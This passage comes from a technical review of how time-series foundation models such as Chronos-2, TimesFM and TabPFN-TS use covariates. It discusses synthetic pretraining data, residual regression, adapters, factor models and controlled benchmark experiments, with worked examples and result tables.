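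The paper concludes that replacing synthetic multivariate data with real data improves forecasts, but its results for individual models don't support this as a general rule. Chronos-2 did better with synthetic data, both alone and combined with real univariate data. GTT, another multivariate model, did better in most cases with synthetic data alone, and about equally well with either kind of multivariate data when real univariate data was added. Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 generally did better with real multivariate data. But both models train on each series separately, so the advantage must come from more useful individual series, not from the relationships among them.

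Training on all three kinds of data gave the lowest error in most settings, with an average MASE 4.5% lower than training on only real univariate and synthetic multivariate data. This is a reason to use all three, but the three-way mixture also had more training examples (60 million rather than 40 million), because Sun and colleagues sampled 20 million from each source.

One of their examples does favour real relationships. In forecasting European electricity load from temperature and solar radiation, Chronos-2 had a MASE of 0.21 after training on real multivariate data and 0.77 after training on synthetic data. Load and weather have a complicated relationship that a random matrix or network may seldom reproduce. However, this is a single, selected example. The real training data also includes many electricity datasets, so exposure to load curves during training could also explain the difference.

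### What the generators may leave out

The generator also influences how strongly a network reacts to a covariate with few past examples. Suppose a shop's history contains n promotions, and sales on those days averaged d units above normal. Daily noise has standard deviation σ, and promotion effects in the training data are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ. The best estimate of the next promotion's effect is then

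d × nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

With three promotions, d = 8 and σ = 2, the estimate is 3.4 if τ is 1 and 7.6 if τ is 5. A network trained on weak effects would forecast less than half of the observed increase, which would be the right response given its training data. Training examples with rare, large effects could correct this, but more layers or better attention would not.

Chronos-2's generator may produce few examples that resemble closures or promotions. It draws the edge weights for its linear delayed relationships from a truncated normal distribution, which limits their size, and its published description has no separate category for either kind of event. The model still handled both in the retail examples that Ansari and colleagues chose, so some of its skill carries over from other kinds of relationship.

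Training on large effects without decoys can lead a model to attribute chance differences to useless covariates. Suppose a useless flag was on for three days that, by chance, averaged 2 units above normal. With τ = 5 and no decoys in training, the best estimate is that the flag adds 1.9 units. If half of the training covariates were decoys, that estimate would fall to 0.9, while the estimate for the real promotion would stay at 7.6. Sparse matrices and causal graphs produce some unrelated series by chance, but t0's hand-designed collection includes them deliberately. Including them has not fully solved the problem, since covariates made t0-alpha's forecasts worse on 11 of 30 fev-bench tasks with known-future covariates. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether t0-alpha ignores covariates that contain no information.

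Long delays between related series may also be missing from the training data. Ansari and colleagues advise users that Chronos-2 captures delayed relationships best when the delay is within about 30 time steps. For longer delays, they suggest further training or a coarser time scale. A 48-hour delay, for example, is 48 steps in hourly data but two in daily data. They do not state the longest delay their data generator produces, so the limit could come from the training examples or from the way the network handles patches. However, the training range is not always a strict limit. Chronos-2 trained on groups of at most 32 series, but Ansari and colleagues saw benefits from sharing information among as many as 256.

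## Adding covariates without pretraining again

Most users cannot retrain a TSFM on better examples, but they can change its inputs and correct its outputs. For example, a regression or a small trained module can account for promotions when the TSFM reads only past sales. Users can also lay out the history as a table, with covariates as extra columns, and give it to a model pretrained on tables.

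### Residual regression

The cheapest method divides the work between a regression and the TSFM. Releases of Google's TimesFM before TimesFM-3 rely on this division, and Google Research added it to version 2.5 in October 2025. It has three steps:

1. Fit a linear regression of the target on the covariates over the history.
2. Subtract the regression's fitted values and let the TSFM forecast what is left, the residual.
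3. Apply the regression to the covariates for the forecast period and add the result to the TSFM's forecast.

Step 3 needs covariate values for the whole forecast period, as *Forecasting megaelectron-volt electron flux in the Earth's outer radiation belt* (2026), which applies the method to space weather, points out. Covariates known only for the past, such as customer counts, therefore need a workaround.

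Suppose a shop sells 50 units on every day except Saturday, when it sells 90, and a promotion adds 30 units. Over ten weeks, the shop runs seven promotions, one on each day of the week. Sales average 85.7 on promotion days and 55.7 on other days, so the regression correctly estimates the effect as 30. Removing that effect leaves a clean weekly cycle, from which the TSFM forecasts 50 for next Tuesday. Adding 30 for a planned promotion gives the right answer, 80.

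Suppose instead that promotions raise sales by half, adding 25 units on a Tuesday and 45 on a Saturday. The regression has only one coefficient for promotions, and it comes out at 28.

| Promotion day | Ordinary sales | Actual sales | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 50 | 75 | 78 | 3 too high |
| Saturday | 90 | 135 | 118 | 17 too low |

Taking logarithms of sales would fix this case, because it turns multiplication into addition. Other interactions need their own columns. If promotions work only in dry weather, the user has to know that and add a column for "promotion and dry".

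The timing of promotions can also bias the regression. If the effect is again fixed at 30 units but all seven promotions fall on Saturdays, the regression estimates it at 68, because the flag also picks up the usual Saturday increase. The forecast for a Tuesday promotion would then be 118 instead of 80. Subtracting 68 also distorts the weekly cycle that the TSFM has to continue, leaving 52 on the promotion Saturdays and 90 on the other three. Adding a Saturday column to the regression solves the problem, because the three Saturdays without promotions make it possible to separate the promotion effect from the usual Saturday increase.

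The two models can also run in the reverse order. The TSFM forecasts earlier parts of the history, and the regression then learns to predict its errors from the covariates. This leaves the weekly cycle to the TSFM, but it can hide the effect of promotions. For example, if seven of ten Saturdays had promotions, the TSFM may forecast the promotion-day value of 120 for every Saturday. Its errors on promotion days are then zero, so the regression finds almost no effect.

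*Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) uses the reverse order for statistics that their publishers later revise. It first takes the median forecast from a frozen Chronos-2, then corrects it with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. The regression's inputs include the last 12 values and the revision history, and it forecasts both the first published figure and the revised one. Fitting the correction properly requires past forecasts made only from the data available at the time.

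Han and colleagues ran the broadest test of residual regression in this literature as part of their work on the UniCA adapter. They applied the regression to two univariate TSFMs on 12 datasets with covariates, and on average it made forecasts less accurate than ignoring the covariates. The average of four error measures, each relative to a forecast that repeats the last value, rose from 0.472 to 0.494 for Chronos-Bolt and from 0.473 to 0.493 for TimesFM. The regression may still have helped on some datasets, and it remains reasonable when effects are additive, immediate and well represented in the history.

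### Adapters

An adapter can learn effects that a single coefficient cannot express, at the cost of some training. Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues (2025), in *ChronosX*, attached two small modules to the original Chronos. One module changes the input and the other changes the output:

e′(t) = e(t) + g₁( e(t), x(t) )

s′(t+1) = s(t+1) + g₂( h(t), x(t+1) )

Here e(t) is the vector for the sales value on day t, x(t) holds the covariates, and h(t) is the network's final internal vector. The scores s(t+1) determine the probability that Chronos assigns to each possible value for the next day. Only the small networks g₁ and g₂ need training.

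Suppose Chronos gives a 90% probability to sales of 60 and 10% to sales of 90. If a promotion makes the output module add 3 to the score for 90, the odds of 90 rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability becomes 69%. Because g₂ receives h(t) as well as the promotion flag, it can learn a larger effect for Saturdays than for Tuesdays.

Pineda Arango and colleagues built 32 synthetic datasets in which a covariate either adds to a wave-like signal or multiplies it. The covariates imitate short shocks, lasting steps, smooth seasonal bumps and autoregressive influences. They also used 18 real datasets, mostly from energy. The table gives the quantile loss relative to Chronos without covariates, which scores 1. The researchers trained TFT and PatchTSTx, two networks that accept covariates, separately on each dataset.

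| | Simple synthetic | Complex synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronosX, with Chronos frozen | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| PatchTSTx | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| TFT | 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.09 |

The adapter reduced the loss by 12% on real data, the best result of any method. But on the simple synthetic data, where the covariate explains nearly everything that the weekly and yearly cycles do not, TFT removed 99% of the loss and the adapter only 26%. Training all of Chronos along with the modules lowered the simple synthetic score to 0.17, so freezing the network had limited the adapter. On real data, the same full training raised the loss to 1.17. Pineda Arango and colleagues suggest this happened because several of the real datasets contain only one series, which is too little data for so many weights.

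They also trained the modules with the covariate inputs removed. This version did worse, so the improvement does not come just from adding parameters and training on the dataset. The main drawback is that users have to train the modules for each new task, so they lose zero-shot forecasting.

ChronosX takes numeric covariates. UniCA, the adapter from Han and colleagues, also accepts categories, text and images by first turning them into ordinary series. A category such as store type becomes a learned vector. A pretrained language encoder converts each text entry into a vector, and a small convolutional network does the same for each image. A trained layer then reduces each vector to a few numbers, four by default in the image experiments, and each number tracked over time forms a new series. In one example with satellite images, one of these series followed the target's regular cycle and another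 also reflected its trend.

UniCA adds covariates to the frozen TSFM at two points. Before the main network, it cuts past covariates into patches and averages across them using data-dependent weights. A learned gate controls how much of this average is added to the target's patches. After the main network, an attention layer combines the network's output with the covariates for the forecast period, and the TSFM's own output layer produces the forecast.

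Han and colleagues tested this on the 12 datasets described above, on a collection with text (Time-MMD), and on solar-power data with satellite images and weather forecasts (MMSP). These are the averaged errors:

| | Chronos-Bolt alone | With UniCA | TimesFM alone | With UniCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 datasets | 0.472 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.472 |
| Text | 0.682 | 0.671 | 0.652 | 0.638 |
| Images and weather | 0.120 | 0.121 | 0.158 | 0.147 |

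The gains are small and depend on both the score and the TSFM the adapter is attached to. By CRPS alone, TimesFM did slightly worse with UniCA than without it on the 12 datasets (0.445 against 0.437), and both TSFMs did slightly worse with text. UniCA still beat full retraining on each task, which raised TimesFM's error on the 12 datasets to 0.539.

On the solar data, TFT had an error of 0.112, lower than either TSFM with UniCA, and adding UniCA's conversion of images into series to TFT reduced its error to 0.103. The synthetic results for ChronosX were similar. When covariates drive most of the target's movement and there is enough data, a network trained on the task can use them better than an adapter on a frozen model. Han and colleagues warn that UniCA assumes covariates line up in time with the target, and that noisy or conflicting covariates can make its forecasts worse.

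Other adapters differ mainly in where they act. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026) describes CoRA, which estimates how relevant each covariate is and uses these estimates to guide what it adds to a largely frozen network. The adapter in *Tafsut* (2026) acts after the frozen model has produced its quantile forecasts. It applies attention across those forecasts, the history and the covariates to produce corrected quantiles.

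### Factors from a panel of series

A company with many related series can summarize them first and pass the summary to a TSFM. Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, did this with 155 daily supply-chain series from Amazon. The series form a tree with one total at the top, 3 series below it, then 12, then 139. A dynamic factor model describes them all as

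Y(t) = ΛF(t) + ε(t)

where Y(t) contains the series, F(t) the factors, Λ the weight of each factor in each series, and ε(t) the remaining noise. The factors here have readable meanings, such as a trend, a yearly cycle, a weekly cycle and the effect of special events. Each series depends on its own factors and on the trends and yearly cycles of the series above it in the tree.

The factor model also forecasts the factors, so a TSFM can use them as known-future covariates, with forecasts in place of known values. Jing and colleagues compared this with simpler inputs, forecasting from 17 starting dates. The table shows how each option changed Chronos-2's mean absolute percentage error over the first 128 days, relative to using only the target's history.

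| Input or method | Top 4 series | Other 151 series |
|---|---|---|
| Event flags | −11% | −1% |
| Event flags and past values of higher-level series | −11% | −2% |
| Factors | −28% | −5% |
| Factors, with Chronos-2 forecasting the factor model's residuals | −32% | −3% |
| Factor model alone, without Chronos-2 | −28% | +72% |

For the top four series, the factor model alone did as well as Chronos-2 with factors, so the large gain there mostly shows that Amazon has a good factor model for its main totals. The factors also improved Chronos-2 on the other 151 series, which is more interesting because the factor model fits those series poorly and forecasts them badly by itself.

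Forecasting the factor model's residuals helped where that model was accurate. On the lower-level series, it carried the model's mistakes into the final forecast, and the root mean squared error was 22% higher than when Chronos-2 received the factors only as covariates.

The past values of higher-level series added very little beyond the event flags, although they contain much of the information behind the factors. Chronos-2 may have been unable to extract the shared movements by itself, or the factors may have helped more because they include values for the forecast period, which the past series do not. The comparison changes both conditions at once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

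Most of the benefit came from the event factor. Used alone, it reduced the error on the top series by 23%, about twice as much as event flags. A flag only marks the date of an event, while the factor also estimates how much sales rise or fall on each day around it. In one example, Chronos-2 missed a dip in sales before an event when given event flags but forecast it when given factors. The trend factor alone made forecasts worse.

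The factors also improved TabPFN-TS and ApolloPFN, but Moirai did worse with any covariates than with none. Building the factor model takes expertise and slow Bayesian estimation, though it may not need to cover every series. For the 139 series at the bottom of the tree, factors from only the top four worked as well as the full set. Jing and colleagues also ran Chronos-2 on eight more company datasets without retuning the factor model, and the version with factors came first or close to first in nearly every comparison. All the data is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

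### Time steps as rows of a table

TabPFN is a network pretrained on synthetic tables to predict a missing column from the others. TabPFN-TS applies it to forecasting by giving each time step its own row. Here are four rows for the shop with a promotion on Friday and Saturday:

| Day number | Weekday sine | Weekday cosine | Promotion | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (Wednesday) | 0.43 | −0.90 | 0 | 52 |
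| 201 (Thursday) | −0.43 | −0.90 | 0 | 48 |
| 202 (Friday) | −0.97 | −0.22 | 1 | To forecast |
| 203 (Saturday) | −0.78 | 0.62 | 1 | To forecast |

The sine and cosine columns place the weekdays on a circle, so that Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Similar columns describe the month and any cycles that the software detects in the history. TabPFN reads the complete rows and fills in the missing sales without training on the shop's data. It can combine columns, so it could learn that promotions have a larger effect on Saturdays. But it cannot use past-only covariates, because a row for a future day would have an empty cell.

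In *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, Potapczynski, Selvam and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach ignores the order of events, because TabPFN treats its rows as an unordered collection and time enters only through the columns. They found that TabPFN-TS extended trends poorly and gave recent data no extra weight. They also constructed a series in which sales build up before each promotion, peak, and then fall below normal. TabPFN-TS missed the build-up and the dip, and forecast too small a peak. In the table above, nothing in Wednesday's row indicates that a promotion is two days away.

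Their own model, ApolloPFN, keeps the table format but adds time in three ways. Its synthetic training tables start from waves that pass through a random network of causes, so neighbouring rows are related. Its attention accounts for the distance between rows. Rows for future days can also attend to each other, so Friday's promotion can affect the forecast for Wednesday. When the researchers added the changes to the network one at a time, position information helped most. ApolloPFN has only 11 million parameters, but it needed its own pretraining, so using it means switching to a new model rather than extending an existing one.

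On retail sales from the M5 competition, ApolloPFN's error was on average 5.7% lower than that of TabPFN-TS. The difference was large for monthly state-level sales of product categories, where ApolloPFN scored 2.09 and TabPFN-TS scored 2.60 on a scaled squared-error measure. Sundial, a univariate time-series foundation model, beat both on daily sales of individual products. At state level, it scored 0.825, compared with 0.875 for ApolloPFN and 0.883 for TabPFN-TS.

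The electricity-price results give less support to the argument about order. The covariates are system load and generation, and the scores are scaled CRPS.

| Market | Chronos, 24 hours | TabPFN-TS, 24 hours | ApolloPFN, 24 hours | Chronos, 48 hours | TabPFN-TS, 48 hours | ApolloPFN, 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Nordic countries | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
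| France | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Belgium | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| PJM (eastern US) | 0.108 | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.050 |

TabPFN-TS beat ApolloPFN in all five markets at 48 hours and in two of them at 24 hours. It also beat the univariate Chronos in eight of the ten comparisons. Using load and generation may therefore matter more for forecasting these prices than representing time correctly, although the tables don't include results for either tabular model without covariates.

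Potapczynski and colleagues left a comparison with Chronos-2 for later work, but Jing and colleagues' supply-chain tests include one. With event flags, ApolloPFN's percentage error on the top four series was 7% higher than Chronos-2's, and TabPFN-TS's was nearly four times Chronos-2's. With factors, TabPFN-TS's error came within 13% of Chronos-2's, perhaps because the projected trend made up for TabPFN-TS's weakness in extending trends.

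Tabular models predict one column, so forecasting several related targets needs a different layout. Jayawardhana, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Using Tabular Prior Fitted Networks*, gave each series its own row at every time step and added a column identifying the series, so twenty series make the table twenty times as long. Compared with forecasting each series separately, this lowered TabPFN-TS's MASE on 60% of the multivariate tasks in GIFT-Eval, but the average improvement was under 1%, and the average quantile loss rose by 3%. The new layout did worse on most tasks from a weather dataset with 21 series.

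*TS-ICL* describes a compromise between the tabular and time-series approaches. Its model has 27 million parameters and also required its own pretraining. An encoder summarizes each series, and the target's summary takes in information from the covariates. The model then builds a vector for each time step from this summary and treats forecasting as regression, with the past time steps as examples. On fev-bench with known-future covariates, it outperformed the tabular models that received the same inputs but trailed Chronos-2. A forecast took about 15 milliseconds, compared with 4 for Chronos-2 and 433 for a version of TabPFN-TS.

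TS-ICL's main advantage is with incomplete histories, because it doesn't need evenly spaced data. In a test without covariates, deleting half of each target's history raised TS-ICL's average MASE on fev-bench from 1.70 to 1.89, and Chronos-2's from 1.62 to 2.44.

### Preparing the inputs

Users can also help a model by constructing better columns. Event flags are the simplest, though in the Amazon tests they helped little outside the main totals. If sales change before or after an event, users can add its timing to every row, for example with a column counting the days until the next promotion. Such a column might have helped TabPFN-TS predict the build-up it missed, but Potapczynski and colleagues changed the model instead of testing this.

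Lagged copies of a covariate can account for delayed effects. When the delay is known, as with the website enquiries that lead sales by 14 days, one shifted copy is enough. When the delay is unknown or the effect is spread over several days, the user can add many copies, each shifted one step further than the last.

Won (2026), in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, tested covariates on simulated machines and circuits whose output depends on past inputs. With their standard covariate options, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS relate the output only to the input at the same moment. When Won changed the future input, their forecasts moved by less than 15% of the correct amount. With 32 lagged copies of the input added as covariates, the TimesFM-2.5 forecasts moved by 81% to 108% of the correct amount.

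The timing and shape of that response were still poor. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means predicting no change, the error ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 across the simulated systems. Won attributes this to fitting an ordinary regression to many strongly correlated columns. But on recorded data from a real circuit, the forecast error fell from 1.08 to 0.20, close to the 0.18 of a classical autoregression with inputs. A user who knows the delay should add only the relevant copies, and ridge regression may help when there are many of them.

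Categories need more care than flags. Chronos-2's target encoding is risky for rare categories because it bases each code on past target values. If a "clearance" day has occurred once, with sales of 140, its code will be close to 140 and will seem to predict sales perfectly in the history. Calculating each code only from earlier days and pulling the codes of rare categories towards the overall average reduce the problem. UniCA learns its codes by training instead, but its published results compare whole adapters, so they don't show which encoding works better.

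Weather raises a different problem because its past values are usually measurements, while its future values are predictions. Suppose demand rises by 10 megawatts per degree, temperatures vary around their seasonal average with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and the weather forecast equals the true temperature plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best estimate of the true departure from the average is then 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of the predicted departure. If the forecast is 5 degrees above average, demand should rise by 40 megawatts, but a model that learned from measured temperatures would add 50.

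The solution is to give the model two weather columns. One holds past forecasts, made with the same lead time as the current ones, and continues into the forecast period. The other holds measured weather and stops at the present. The model can then learn from the history how far to trust a weather forecast. This follows from the arithmetic of noisy inputs, but how much it helps a TSFM in practice is not yet known. If a weather service already shrinks its forecasts towards the average, as some do, the first column matters less for the size of the effect but still shows how uncertain it is.

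### Events described in words

A flag is useful only if the history contains similar events. If a shop has never closed before, a TSFM can't learn from a column of zeros and ones that a closure means zero sales. A language model can infer this from a sentence such as "closed for repairs from Tuesday to Sunday". *Context is Key*, a benchmark that Williams, Ashok and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests this ability with 71 tasks in which the accompanying text is essential to a good forecast. In their comparison, prompting a language model with the numbers and the text gave better forecasts than the statistical models and TSFMs did. Because every task depends on the text, this result doesn't show that language models are better at forecasting ordinary series. The models they tested are also far behind those of late 2026.

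Text that merely accompanies a series seems to add much less, judging by UniCA's small gains on Time-MMD. A language model can also turn an announcement into an "Open" column for a TSFM that accepts covariates. This adds knowledge of the event to the TSFM's forecast of the ordinary days around it, but the TSFM still needs past closures to learn the column's effect. For a first closure, the user would have to set the forecast to zero directly.

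## Experiments where the right answer is known

When a covariate barely improves a forecast on real data, it is often unclear whether the covariate carries little useful information or the model fails to use it. Constructed data can settle the question, because researchers know exactly how the covariate affects the target and how good a forecast could be. Newly generated series also cannot have leaked into a model's pretraining data, as public datasets often have. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study of TimesFM-3, cites a count in which only about 6% of 401 evaluation datasets were absent from the pretraining data of all 22 TSFMs examined.

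### A covariate that contains the answer

Using a test suite they call SimpleTimeBench, Ghoroghchian and colleagues found that Chronos-2 underestimates exponential growth. The suite generates series from 28 processes: 4 trends, 6 regular cycles, 3 cycles that change over time, 9 kinds of white noise, and 6 irregular processes such as random walks. They tested Chronos-2, the original Moirai and the first version of Datadog's Toto.

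On trends and cycles, all three models tended to err towards the historical average. The forecast was on the same side of the true value as the average 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. These percentages show how often forecasts erred towards the average, but not by how much. On straight-line trends, Chronos-2 did so 98% of the time, yet its error was only 1% of the error from forecasting the historical average. The bias matters much more on exponential growth, where the true series moved 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecast did.

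The covariate test uses a copy of the target that runs 48 steps ahead. Each series has 208 steps of history, and the task is to forecast the next 48. If y is the target and x the covariate, then

x(t) = y(t + 48)

The lead equals the forecast horizon, so the last 48 values of x are exactly the values to forecast. A model could work out the rule from the 160 perfectly matching pairs earlier in the history, and its error would then be zero.

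The table gives errors relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. The middle column gives the errors when the covariate is an unrelated series from the same process.

| Model and process | History only | Unrelated covariate | Copy 48 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, random walk | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Chronos-2, normal white noise | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Chronos-2, exponential growth | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
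| Moirai, random walk | 1.07 | 4.75 | 5.06 |
| Toto, random walk | 1.09 | 4.63 | 4.96 |
| Moirai, random jumps between levels | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| Toto, random jumps between levels | 1.04 | 2.07 | 2.25 |

Chronos-2 made almost no use of the copy on random walks and white noise, where the target's own history is least informative, but it gained more on exponential growth. Moirai and Toto got much worse with any covariate, and by nearly the same amount. Results from two networks with different designs are unlikely to match to the second decimal by chance, so the cause may lie in the test code they share. These rows are therefore weak evidence about either model.

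A lead of 48 steps is exactly three of Chronos-2's 16-step patches, so the network does not have to shift values within a patch, and patch alignment cannot explain the result.

The long lead and short history are more plausible causes. The lead was 48 steps, longer than the roughly 30 steps that Ansari and colleagues give as Chronos-2's best range. The history was 208 steps, compared with about 2,000 in the simulation by Podest and colleagues, where a delayed covariate helped Chronos-2 a great deal.

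In a further check, Ghoroghchian and colleagues had Chronos-2 forecast a random walk and gave it a copy of that walk, with no lead, as a known-future covariate. Chronos-2 reproduced the target almost perfectly. Shifting the leading copy forward by 48 steps would produce exactly this input. Chronos-2 can therefore copy from another series when the values line up, but it failed to find the 48-step lead.

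### Further training on leading covariates

To separate the effects of architecture and training, Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on the 15 noise and irregular processes, each with its leading copy, using 100,000 series per process. The median reduction was 24% in relative error and 17% in percentage error.

On random walks, the relative error fell from 1.02 to 0.77, and on normal white noise from 0.74 to 0.53. Series with isolated spikes were an exception, and their error rose slightly from 0.44 to 0.46. The percentage error also rose sharply on several kinds of noise, probably because it divides by values close to zero.

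The architecture was the same before and after, so it cannot be the whole reason for the original failure. The loss was still falling when training ended, so longer training might have improved the result. But 0.77 is still far from zero, and the task was easier than the one users need solved. The lead was always 48 steps, so the network could learn to copy from three patches back without learning to find an unknown lead.

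In another run, the researchers trained Chronos-2 on all 28 processes at once, with and without useful covariates. With the covariates, the median reduction in relative error was only about 1.4%, and the model still made poor use of the leading copies. They suggest that a bottleneck in the architecture prevents the model from learning so many simple patterns together.

The training mixture could also explain much of this. SimpleTimeBench has three modes: a single series, a series with unrelated companions, and a series with a copy that leads it. Copying helps only in the third mode, but 13 of the 28 processes there are trends or cycles that a model can mostly forecast from the target's history. If the modes were equally common, using the covariate would help a lot in only about 18% of the training examples. The run did level off, so the difficulty is real, but a run with one learning rate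 and one mixture can't show whether the cause is a limit of the network or poor training.

### A river and a share price

Ghoroghchian and colleagues also compared Chronos-2 with DLinear on two real series. Their version of DLinear accepts a covariate, has 840 parameters and takes a few minutes to train on an ordinary processor.

The first series is the hourly flow of the Delaware River at Trenton, New Jersey. Its covariate is the flow at Montague, about 100 miles upstream, where changes arrive roughly 14 hours earlier. The second series is the daily closing price of Nvidia shares from 2020 to 2025, and its covariate gives the price 16 days ahead. Such a covariate isn't available in practice, but it makes a clean test. In both cases, the forecast horizon equals the covariate's lead time.

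| Series and error measure | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with covariate | DLinear alone | DLinear with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River, MASE | 7.16 | 6.74 | 8.82 | 6.69 |
| River, percentage error | 6.05 | 5.88 | 7.16 | 6.07 |
| River, squared error (millions) | 8.99 | 8.05 | 12.8 | 6.05 |
| Nvidia, MASE | 10.56 | 9.90 | 11.29 | 4.29 |
| Nvidia, squared error | 65.8 | 57.8 | 71.8 | 11.5 |

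On the river data, adding the covariate reduced DLinear's MASE by 24% and Chronos-2's by only 6%. The two models still ended with about the same MASE, because Chronos-2's was much lower before the covariate was added. Chronos-2 had a slightly lower percentage error.

On squared error, however, which gives the most weight to large misses, DLinear with the covariate was 25% better than Chronos-2. This is probably because DLinear more closely followed the surges that the upstream gauge warns of. Enlarged plots of the highest peak support this explanation. DLinear's forecast rose with the surge, while Chronos-2's was late and too low. The upstream gauge therefore contained information that Chronos-2 did not use. But the test covers only about the last five weeks of data from one river.

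The Nvidia result is harder to explain away because the 16-day lead is exactly one Chronos-2 patch and well within the recommended range, and the history covers several years. Chronos-2 still gained only 6%, against 62% for DLinear. DLinear had the advantage of training on this relationship, but Chronos-2 had the same history as context. This is the best evidence in the study that Chronos-2 has trouble with past-only leading indicators, though it comes from a single series.

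### Covariates with an immediate effect

Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, tested covariates that act on the target at the same time step. They supplied the covariates' values over the forecast period too, so neither model had to find a lead. They used four relationships:

- Identity: the covariate is the target itself.
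- Sum: the target is X + Y.
- Aggregate: the target is √(road traffic) + electricity use − (solar output)².
- Quadratic: the target is 5 + 10X + 20Y².

The identity and aggregate tests use real hourly data, while the other two use synthetic series. The table shows some of the results on real data. The errors are mean squared errors, computed after scaling each series by the mean and standard deviation of its history.

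| Test | Hours of history / forecast | Chronos-2 alone | Chronos-2 with covariates | TabPFN-TS alone | TabPFN-TS with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, electricity | 1,344 / 336 | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.237 | 0.006 |
| Identity, solar | 168 / 24 | 0.127 | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Identity, traffic | 24 / 24 | 1.749 | 1.557 | 3.124 | 1.155 |
| Aggregate | 1,344 / 336 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
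| Aggregate | 168 / 24 | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.361 | 0.001 |

Without covariates, Chronos-2 forecast better than TabPFN-TS in all of these tests. With the target itself as a covariate, TabPFN-TS had the lower error in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and history length. The covariate also reduced Chronos-2's error, by 30% to 96% when it had at least a week of history. Both models did badly with a single day of history, although ordinary regression could recover the relationship between covariate and target from two different points.

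The strangest result is from the aggregate test, where three covariates determine the target exactly. Given these covariates, TabPFN-TS reduced its error to almost nothing, but Chronos-2 got slightly worse at every history length. Chronos-2 had copied one of the three, electricity use, well in the identity test. Berthelier and colleagues do not explain the difference. They built only one such dataset, so the cause could be the combination of three covariates, the squared and square-root terms, or the relative sizes of the terms.

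The results of the synthetic tests depend much more on the horizon. In the sum test, TabPFN-TS had a lower error than Chronos-2 in all 14 settings with a 24-step horizon, but in only 32 of the 70 settings with longer horizons. With 168 steps of a random walk as history, TabPFN-TS had an error of 0.008 at a 24-step horizon, compared with 0.015 for Chronos-2. At 336 steps, the errors were 0.784 for TabPFN-TS and 0.228 for Chronos-2. In the quadratic test, TabPFN-TS had the lower error in 77 of 84 settings.

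TabPFN-TS probably falls behind at longer horizons because it is weak at extrapolation. A random walk tends to wander outside its earlier range, and the sum then takes values that the history does not contain. *From Tables to Time* (2025), which introduced TabPFN-TS, reports a similar problem. In its tests of ten kinds of synthetic covariate effect, adding covariates helped with most of them, including pulses and ramps, but gave little benefit when the target followed a linear trend beyond the range of the history.

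Berthelier and colleagues then added a dependence on the previous value of the target:

Z(t) = 5 + 10X(t) + 20Y(t)² + φZ(t − 1)

With φ at 0.8, 80% of the previous value carries over, so covariates from many earlier steps still affect today's target. On one of the two synthetic datasets, with 1,344 steps of history and a 24-step horizon, raising φ from 0 to 0.8 increased TabPFN-TS's error from nearly zero to 0.341. Chronos-2's error changed little, from 0.060 to 0.049. Chronos-2 took the lead because TabPFN-TS got worse, as one would expect of a model whose rows contain only the current covariates. The researchers had also left out the time columns in this test. Lagged copies of X and Y might recover some of the lost accuracy.

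### Forecasting a data centre under new settings

Planners often want to know what would happen under conditions they have not tried. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of this kind with 37,665 tasks built from 100 target series, which come from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each history contains one or more events during which some covariates move away from their normal values. The task is to forecast the target through one more event, given the covariate values during that event.

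One target is the power draw of a server, and one of its covariates is the processor's clock speed. If an event multiplies the clock speed by f, the power draw in watts changes from P to

P′ = 105.5 + f(P − 105.5) + 2.2|f − 1|

The first term is the server's idle power. Suppose the server normally draws 150 watts, and the history contains one event that doubled the clock speed at its peak and another that quadrupled it.

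| Event | Clock speed relative to normal | Power draw at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First past event | 2 times | 197 W |
| Second past event | 4 times | 290 W |
| Replay future | 4 times | 290 W |
| Novel future | 10 times | 570 W |

A Replay future repeats the covariate values of a past event. A Novel future goes beyond past values, here by adding between 5 and 12 to the largest past factor. Gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost would forecast about 290 watts for both futures, because they cannot extend a relationship beyond the values in their training data. A straight line fitted to the past events would be correct here, but many of the benchmark's other relationships are curved.

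The main score is the percentage reduction in quantile loss relative to a forecast that repeats the last value. The second column uses linear regression on the covariates as the baseline instead.

| Model | Skill against last value | Skill against linear regression | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 63.1% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 59.6% | 355 |
| t0-gamma | 64.5% | 51.1% | 0.04 |
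| TimesFM-3 | 61.6% | 46.9% | 0.42 |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 45.3% | 0.08 |
| Timestral | 59.2% | 43.5% | 0.05 |
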